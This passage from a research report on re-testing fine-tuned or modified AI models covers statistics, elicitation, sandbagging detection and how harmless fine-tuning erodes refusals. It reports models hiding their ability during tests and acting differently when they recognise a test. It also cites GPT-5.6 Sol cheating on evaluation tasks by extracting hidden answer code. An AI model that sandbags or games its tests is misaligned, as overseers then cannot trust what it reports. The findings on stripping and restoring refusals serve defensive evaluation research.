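Correcting for multiple comparisons often changes conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a result with a p-value of about 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, that was not significant after correction across 11 results.

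In safety testing, a strict correction also makes a real change easier to miss. Testers could instead use the ordinary 5 per cent level for a first round and repeat only the flagged tests, with new questions. An unchanged model would be flagged in both rounds of a given test about one time in 400, so the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm across the 20 tests would be about 5 per cent. Since few tests would need a second round, testers could use more questions in it.

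### Error bars on small tests

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often small because each task takes an expert days to write or grade, but the usual formulas for error bars assume a large sample. In simulations reported in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

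The usual formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because it gives a standard error of zero. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, this implies that it could never solve one. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with Bayesian methods, runs from 0 to 16 per cent. Comparisons between versions can fail in the same way. If no answers change on a 50-question test, the usual interval for the change in score has no width, but the Wilson interval for the share of answers that would change on similar questions reaches about 7 per cent.

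Error bars are also too narrow when testers treat related questions as independent. Kaplan's test of self-interest has 180 prompts, but they are six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so the analysis treats them as a sample of 30. If a model responded the same way to all six paraphrases of each question, treating the 180 prompts as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4. Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

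Refusal tests can be particularly imprecise. Kaplan's test used 35 harmful requests, and its minimum detectable change ranged from 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, refused 87 per cent of the requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79 per cent afterwards, a difference within the noise. A 35-question test would probably miss a fall in Larch's refusal rate from 97 to 90 per cent, which would more than triple the number of harmful answers getting past its filter, from 3 to 10 per 1,000 requests.

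### What one checkpoint shows about a recipe

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the base model, the data and the settings. Each run of a recipe starts with a different random seed, a number that sets things like the order of the training examples, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

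Choi and colleagues trained models to recognise made-up answers to questions, running each of 36 training recipes 59 times (2,124 runs in total). They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70 (guessing gives 0.50). With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them with scores close to guessing. The mean was 0.884, though almost none of the runs scored near that. Of the 27 recipes with a mean above 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

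One successful checkpoint is very weak evidence of how often a recipe fails. If the failure rate is β, the chance of N successful runs in a row is (1 − β)^N. To be 90 per cent confident that a recipe fails at most 10 per cent of the time, a developer needs 22 successful runs in a row, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. It takes 59 to be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, and 459 to be 99 per cent confident of a rate of at most 1 per cent. After five successful runs in a row, a developer can only be 90 per cent confident that the rate is below 37 per cent, and after one, that it is below 90 per cent.

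A recipe's failure rate matters to a company that reruns the recipe for every customer or update and tests only some of the resulting models. It also matters to a regulator who wants to exempt a type of modification based on experiments like those Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. If each experiment uses one run, the random seed could make a harmless method look risky or a risky one look safe. A developer that tests the exact checkpoint it will serve does not need to know the failure rate, because the test results apply to that checkpoint.

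Changing the training data changes the recipe, so the old failure rate may no longer apply. A recipe for BERT-base, a small language model, had no failures in 59 runs on question answering. With the same training settings, 20 of 29 runs on dialogue failed. Buyers currently have little way to learn a recipe's failure rate. Choi and colleagues checked the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found no failure rates. Only three of the models had documented results from more than one run.

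These experiments measured whether narrow classifiers worked at all, so the failure rates don't show how often fine-tuning a chatbot would weaken its refusals. Some recipes give similar results with different seeds. When Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on harmful medical advice with two seeds, the share of acceptable answers on the self-interest test fell by 12.1 and 12.4 points. But *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two seeds for each of two model designs and found a statistically significant difference in prediction error between the seeds for one design. A significant difference between two checkpoints is therefore not enough to show that one recipe is better than the other.

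Chance can also affect the results of quantisation. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of rounding weights to 4 bits, use a small sample of text to decide how to round. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark on which Singh compared them, drawing a different sample from the same collection of text changed which method performed better.

### Changes in prompts, settings and graders

Comparing the original and modified models' answers question by question removes most of the chance variation that comes from which questions are on the test, but everything else about the two tests has to match. Kaplan tested the same unmodified model on several rented servers, and its scores differed by up to about 3 points. That is as large as the smallest change Kaplan's most precise test could detect, so testers should run both versions side by side.

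The wording of a prompt can affect one version of a model more than another. Zhang and Yang asked two versions of Mistral-Small to score research proposals. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning increased the spread of the newer version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53, but had no effect on the older version. Anyone comparing the two with a single wording would have mistaken part of this effect for a general difference between them. Using several wordings, as Kaplan did, makes this mistake less likely.

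Test settings can affect a result far more than sampling error does. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a version fine-tuned only on correct answers. On the self-interest test, the first model's share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower with step-by-step reasoning switched on, well within the noise, and 30 points lower with it switched off. The test could detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on, but adding more questions in that setting would not have revealed the drop with reasoning off. Operators often switch reasoning off to save money, so a safety test should cover both settings.

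Many tests use another language model to grade answers, and upgrading the grader can be mistaken for a change in the model under test. Zhang and Yang graded the same set of research proposals with a model and its successor from each of three model families. The new Qwen grader was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral grader gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Adjusting the average would correct most of the shift in the Qwen grader's scores, but it would not restore the distinctions the Mistral grader no longer made.

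Testers can avoid this problem by saving the reference version's answers and having one grader score both sets. Errors that affect both versions equally then cancel out. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variation in the comparisons. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision more than using a better grader. But a consistent safety grader can still be inaccurate if it repeatedly mistakes the same harmful answers for refusals.

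### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Near the top of a test's range, a large improvement in ability produces a small change in the score. On the S-shaped curve of standard test theory, with a steepness of 1, raising ability by one unit takes a model from 50 to 73 per cent on questions of one difficulty. The same increase takes a model from 95 to only 98 per cent. Scores vary less near the ceiling, but detecting the second improvement would still take about eight times as many questions if scores are independent.

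Once a model succeeds on every attempt at a test, its success rate can't show further improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rate clearly separates both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra.

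The newer model was still faster and cheaper than its predecessor, with a median run that took about 15 hours and cost $168. But these figures cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a harder network. The institute describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities.

An equivalence test doesn't solve this problem. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied one with a five-point margin to eight models that scored at the top of its scale. Even a clear pass there would show only that the scores are equal. A benchmark used for re-verification should place the reference version around the middle of its range and include enough harder questions to register an improvement.

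### When the scoring rule outweighs the change

How testers decide what counts as a correct answer can affect the score more than modifying the model does. Singh tested one fixed model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Changing the rule that a program used to find the final answer in the model's text raised the score from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent on the same text. This was one model on one test, but the increase was larger than any effect of compression in the study.

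Cheating creates a harder version of this problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

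| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Instead, METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

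The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase represents about a year and a half of progress, much more than most fine-tunes could plausibly add.

None of METR's rules for scoring cheating fully separates capability from propensity. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop cheating and changes nothing else. The score may rise if cheating counts as failure, because the model now makes honest attempts at tasks it could already do, and may fall if cheating counts as success. Testers should therefore report both versions' cheating rates alongside their scores, and calculate the change in score under more than one rule.

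METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Small differences between models are as hard to detect when scores are zero as when they are perfect.

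Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but differences in task length are hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, whereas outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that required new tests whenever a model's time horizon doubled would respond to small improvements within the 2-to-30-minute range but overlook larger ones outside it.

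## Telling a new capability from one the model already had

When fine-tuning raises a model's test score, the model may have learned something new, or it may now show more reliably what it could already do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between how well a model does on a test and the best it could do. Fine-tuning can raise the score by narrowing this gap, without adding any ability, so comparing scores from before and after training does not separate the two effects.

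### Reliability and reach

Suppose a model solves a task in 5 per cent of independent attempts. The chance that it fails 64 times in a row is 0.95^64, or about 4 per cent, so it has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 60 per cent per attempt, the gain is 55 percentage points with one attempt but less than 4 with 64. Given 18 attempts, the original model is as likely to solve the task as the fine-tuned model is in one. The training may have improved the model's reliability more than it expanded what the model can do.

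Researchers call this measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Two models with the same single-attempt score can have very different abilities. On a 100-question test, one model could score 5 per cent by solving every question one time in 20, and another by always solving the same five questions and never any others. If each model had 64 attempts per question and needed only one to be correct, the first would score about 96 per cent and the second would still score 5. If fine-tuning then raised both single-attempt scores to 60 per cent, the first model might only have become more reliable, but the second would have gained at least 55 questions that it could never solve before.

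The measure works only if the model can't guess the answer. On a four-option question, 64 random guesses almost always include the right one.

### Why both matter for risk

If fine-tuning only revealed an ability the model already had, the original evaluation underestimated the reference version. Anyone with a copy of that version may be able to use the ability too, so testers need to correct the old result as well as record the new one. If the ability is new, the old result is still correct, and the concern is the modified model and the recipe that produced it.

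Better reliability can be dangerous in itself, especially when an attacker cannot check every attempt. It also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that has to complete three steps in a row succeeds about once in 8,000 tries if it completes each step 5 per cent of the time, and more than once in five if it completes each step 60 per cent of the time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that improvements of this kind create new capabilities. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 per cent of the time, it solves the problem in 0.24 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent per step, it solves the problem in 16.8 per cent of attempts. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Accuracy on the chains closely tracked the product of the accuracies on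 the separate steps. Whether such an improvement counts as a new ability depends on whether one looks at the steps or the chain. A safety evaluator should care about the chain, because someone planning an attack needs all the steps to work.

### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can greatly raise single-attempt scores, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that the base model could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters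 was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent with a single attempt at each problem, but falls from 98 to 50 per cent with 64 attempts.

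Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses by reading its reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it had solved in under 5 per cent of attempts. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance. The paper's further claim, that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model, has less support. A comparison of how likely the base model was to produce that reasoning covered only two problems.

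In the same study, by contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept scoring well above its base model as the number of attempts grew, presumably because DeepSeek-R1's examples contained methods that the base model lacked.

One reply was that the reinforcement learning had been too short. NVIDIA researchers trained a model for thousands of steps with a recipe called ProRL, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this question by question, usually with thousands of attempts at each. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once.

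Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If a model solves a question once, on average, in the number of attempts allowed, then almost half the time it will solve that question in only one of two identical runs. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses were 3.6 times as common.

ProRL did extend the range of problems the model could solve in some cases. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plotted. More often, ProRL made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, the ProRL model was right 96 per cent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the base model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

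The limit may lie partly in how the training samples answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains. At the five-step example's success rate of 0.24 per cent, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 4 per cent of the time, and a group of 512 about 71 per cent. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of attempts from 16 to 512 for a ProRL model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps, and the model began to improve again.

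Cai and colleagues instead combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability may have come from the teacher, as in distillation, but the number of examples was tiny. A modifier could therefore enable a model to solve new problems using a data set too small to set off any compute-based trigger for re-evaluation.

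The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create methods without a teacher comes from small, artificial tasks in which researchers can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the two hardest groups of problems, the original model solved none in 1,024 attempts, while the rewarded model could solve them reliably within 16. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid shortcut. But these problems were hard because the step-by-step solution did not fit within the model's 256-token output limit. The original model might have solved some of them with a higher limit, so part of the apparent new ability may depend on that setting.

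By late 2026, the debate had moved from whether reinforcement learning creates abilities to when it does. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that this question can't be answered without knowing what the base model can already do. The framework assesses how often the base model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the separate steps.

| Complete solutions from the base model | Separate steps | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
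|---|---|---|
| Common enough to find by sampling | Reliable | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Very rare or absent | Reliable | Can teach the model to combine the steps, but only if some attempts succeed |
| Very rare or absent | Unreliable | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

Qu's experiments used three small models and synthetic tasks, but other work has found similar results. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains when models had 128 attempts at each problem, but only if pre-training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard. This would explain why studies of ordinary maths and coding tend to find better reliability, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles find new abilities. But in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning strengthened separate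 maths skills while accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, reports that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing behaviour, but it did not test long runs like ProRL's.

For safety testing, a capability should count as new only if the earlier model failed to show it within a stated number of attempts. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, however small, so no amount of sampling can prove that an ability was absent. If a model fails all of 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. A sensible limit is the number of attempts that an attacker could realistically make and check.

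### Fine-tuning as a measuring instrument

Repeated sampling finds abilities that a model shows occasionally. It is much less useful for abilities that ordinary prompts almost never bring out, and a little fine-tuning may work better for those. If one worked example greatly improves a model's virology answers, it probably revealed knowledge the model already had, because a single example cannot teach much virology.

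To test how well they can draw out a model's hidden skills, researchers need a model with a hidden skill of known strength. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

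On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the skill if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's first attempts were not too poor.

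The method also had clear failures. Adding more demonstrations did not restore full performance when they were often wrong. In explaining mistakes in code, the models fell well short of their performance with the password, even after good demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, but one that includes a bilingual dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the skill. By this definition, a model does not possess an ability that only fine-tuning can bring out. The definition suits a model that people can only prompt, but it is too narrow for one that customers can fine-tune, since they could bring out the ability themselves.

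Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, later made the hidden skills harder to find by using "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal calculations as well as its answers when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on programming. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) used both kinds of model to test a method that looks for hidden skills in a model's internal connections.

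### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its ability during a test. Evaluators worry that a developer could train a model to do this to fool a regulator, or that a capable model could do it to avoid restrictions. Unlearning could accidentally have a similar effect if it hid a dangerous skill without removing it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find those two. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it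 judged two of the five correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Training on different tasks, or training the models not to refuse, did not work.

For re-verification, testers can train copies of the reference version and the modified version on the same few demonstrations and compare the results. They do not need to know whether a low score was deliberate. If the difference between the versions disappears, the modification probably changed how readily the model showed an ability it already had. If the difference remains, the case for a new ability is stronger, although the demonstrations may have brought out more of one version's ability than the other's.

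These experiments are encouraging, but the researchers had installed the hidden skills themselves and knew how to demonstrate them. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might be harder to unlock than a password-locked one. Human experts may also be unable to write good demonstrations of a skill if the model is better at it than they are. Reinforcement learning is a weak substitute in that case, because it has nothing to reinforce if the model never makes a good attempt.

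A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fine-tuning can then change the score by making the model better or worse at recognising tests, without changing its ability. Testers can check for this by presenting some of the tasks as ordinary work and seeing whether the original and fine-tuned models each score the same on them as on the obvious test. This check fails if a model still recognises those tasks as a test.

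### Practice at the test and changes of format

Training can also raise a score by teaching the model how a particular test works. If Larch's biology data included thousands of multiple-choice exam questions, some of its 8-point gain in virology might come from practice at choosing between four options. Unlike training on the test's own questions, this is not cheating, but it still makes the gain a poor measure of new biological knowledge.

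Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before testing it. Larch's testers could fine-tune both versions on exam questions from unrelated subjects. If the gap then shrank from 8 points to 3, about 5 points of the original gain would have come from familiarity with the format.

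Training can raise a model's scores by bringing out ability it already had. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning with spurious rewards improved one Qwen model's maths scores. Those rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so they cannot have taught the model any maths, and it must already have been able to do better.

The opposite mistake is to treat a change in format as a loss of ability. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse at some tasks between March and June. The share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent, and its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had dropped from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model.

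Narayanan and Kapoor disputed that reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which stopped the output from running, and the test did not check whether the code inside was correct. In the other test, every number was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the fall in accuracy mostly reflected a different default guess.

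The behaviour had still changed, and a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have had a real problem. But the results did not show that the model had lost the ability to program or to recognise primes. Removing the formatting marks from the code and adding non-prime numbers to the test would have distinguished a change in behaviour from a loss of ability.

### What a fair comparison requires

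Testers should put equal effort into eliciting capabilities from both versions. Suppose Larch scored 38 per cent last year, and the fine-tuned version scores 46 with this year's better prompts. If the testers try equally hard with the old version and it now scores 43, fine-tuning added 3 points and better testing added the other 5. The old version's margin below the limit of 50 has also shrunk from 12 points to 7, although its weights haven't changed.

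Equal effort may mean using different prompts for the two versions. Wording that testers refined on the old version may suit it better than the new one, so they should spend the same time and try the same number of prompts on each. Both versions should get the same tools, number of attempts, length limit and practice examples. Testers should choose prompts on one set of questions and calculate scores on another. Otherwise, one version may look better only because its prompts happened to suit those questions.

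This comparison shows what the modification did, but it should not be used to dismiss a high score. A new version that scores 52 is over the limit even if the original model already had the ability.

Developers disclose elicitation methods unevenly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared published information on eight models current in late 2025. It found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed more. Anthropic, for example, reported that when it tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help with weapons, it used tools, prompts revised after studying failures, and a variant trained to be helpful without refusing. OpenAI reported using similar variants of GPT-5 where relevant, but did not say in which tests.

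The comparison lists what each developer did with its new model, but not whether it did the same with the previous one. The number of attempts also differed, with OpenAI reporting 12 on some hacking tests and Google DeepMind reporting between 10 and 50. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time would have a 46 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 50.

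## How fine-tuning brings back what safety training suppressed or removed

How easily fine-tuning can bring back a dangerous ability depends on how the developer tried to suppress or remove it. Suppose Larch's developer wants to stop it from helping people grow dangerous viruses. Refusal training teaches Larch to decline such questions but leaves its knowledge of virology in the weights. Unlearning is meant to erase that knowledge. Data filtering keeps the relevant texts out of pre-training, so that Larch never learns the material. The three resulting versions of Larch might do equally badly on a virology test, but fine-tuning would affect them differently. The version that refuses can regain its full ability quickly, because it still has the knowledge. The unlearned version may regain most of its ability if the unlearning only hid the knowledge. The version trained on filtered data has nothing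 to regain, so a modifier would have to teach it virology.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Training a model on harmful answers predictably makes it give more of them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, harmless data sets can also weaken refusals, "though to a lesser extent", so developers now have to worry about fine-tuning by ordinary customers as well as malicious ones.

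In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 harmless instructions and answers. The rate of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests rose from 6 to 75 per cent for Llama and from 7 to 64 per cent for Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent this. The rate rose from 0 to 86 per cent for a version of Llama trained on 256 additional safety examples, and from 0 to 60 per cent for one trained on 10,000.

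The table shows how the standard Llama model's results depended on the type and amount of training. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on the MMLU knowledge test.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
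| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Changing all the weights damaged the model so much that few companies would use it. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability after 100 examples mild, but Llama's MMLU score fell by 13.6 points, and after 5,000 examples it was little better than chance. Llama with an adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it still works well but gives unsafe answers to almost half of harmful requests. A company that checked only its usefulness would have no reason to hold it back. The same training left Qwen's rate of unsafe answers at only 9 per cent, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

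Screening out training examples that push the weights in a direction that conflicts with refusing may reduce the loss of refusals, but it won't prevent it. One explanation attributes the loss to a few unusual examples of this kind. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on examples with little such conflict, which they picked in two different ways. The model still gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

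They propose instead that safety training builds a narrow connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. To look for this connection, they measured how sensitive the model's refusals and its answers to science questions were to small changes in its weights. The single most sensitive direction in each part of the network accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the final layer's sensitivity rose about elevenfold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science. A small change to that layer could therefore stop the model from refusing while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

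The researchers also tracked how the model leaned towards refusing or complying from layer to layer. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 per cent of the original preference for refusing. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next word directly from the final layer's state, so replacing that state nearly amounts to replacing the answer.

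### Repairing refusals

The fact that safe behaviour is so easy to restore is more convincing evidence that the underlying safety training survives. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0 after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the fine-tuned models must still have been able to recognise harmful requests. Starting each answer with a fixed apology, without any further training, cut the rate of unsafe answers from 86 to 35 per cent in one version of Llama and from 60 to 2 per cent in another.

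A company that offers a fine-tuning service could test refusals after each customer's fine-tune, add a few safety examples if the model failed, and test it again. The second test should include harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would also pass the refusal test.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, concluding that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. For six models, they compared how well the original and fine-tuned versions predicted a set of harmful texts. The correlation between the two versions was at least 0.77, and above 0.99 for four models, while for ordinary texts it was never higher than 0.55. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the texts equally, so a model that had become more likely to produce every one of them could still score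 close to 1. The repair method they built on this idea is stronger support, because it reduced harmful responses to between 0 and 3 per cent on three models.

Some repairs need no safety data. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and separates the result into a strong, structured part and a remainder that looks like random noise. Abro and Tahir keep the first part, which they take to be what the model learned from the task, and discard the second. Across 14 fine-tuned models, this recovered an average of about 81 per cent of the performance lost on other tests and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy on the fine-tuning task. They report that it also restored safety lost to harmless fine-tuning.

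All these repair experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way. A repair also changes the weights again, and in one case restoring Llama's refusals lowered its score on a reading test by more than 10 points. Evaluators therefore need to test the repaired version, because the original results and those from just before the repair don't apply to it.

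### Why safety scores for fine-tuned models can mislead

These findings depend on counting unsafe answers correctly, which is harder for a fine-tuned model than for an ordinary one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council studied this problem in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They trained LoRA adapters for four models on harmless data sets, then gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded the answers. The table shows the share it marked as harmful for the most accurate version from each fine-tune.

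| Fine-tuned on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning made the smallest model somewhat less safe in every case, but it made Qwen 4B much safer in three cases out of four. The two very high figures come from training on multiple-choice science, which taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter. They often answered requests for dangerous instructions the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe even though a single letter contains no dangerous instructions, so it counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

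The conclusion can also depend on which harmful prompts testers choose. After training on school maths, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one of the four prompt collections and less safe on another. A developer who used either of these two collections alone could report its result in good faith.

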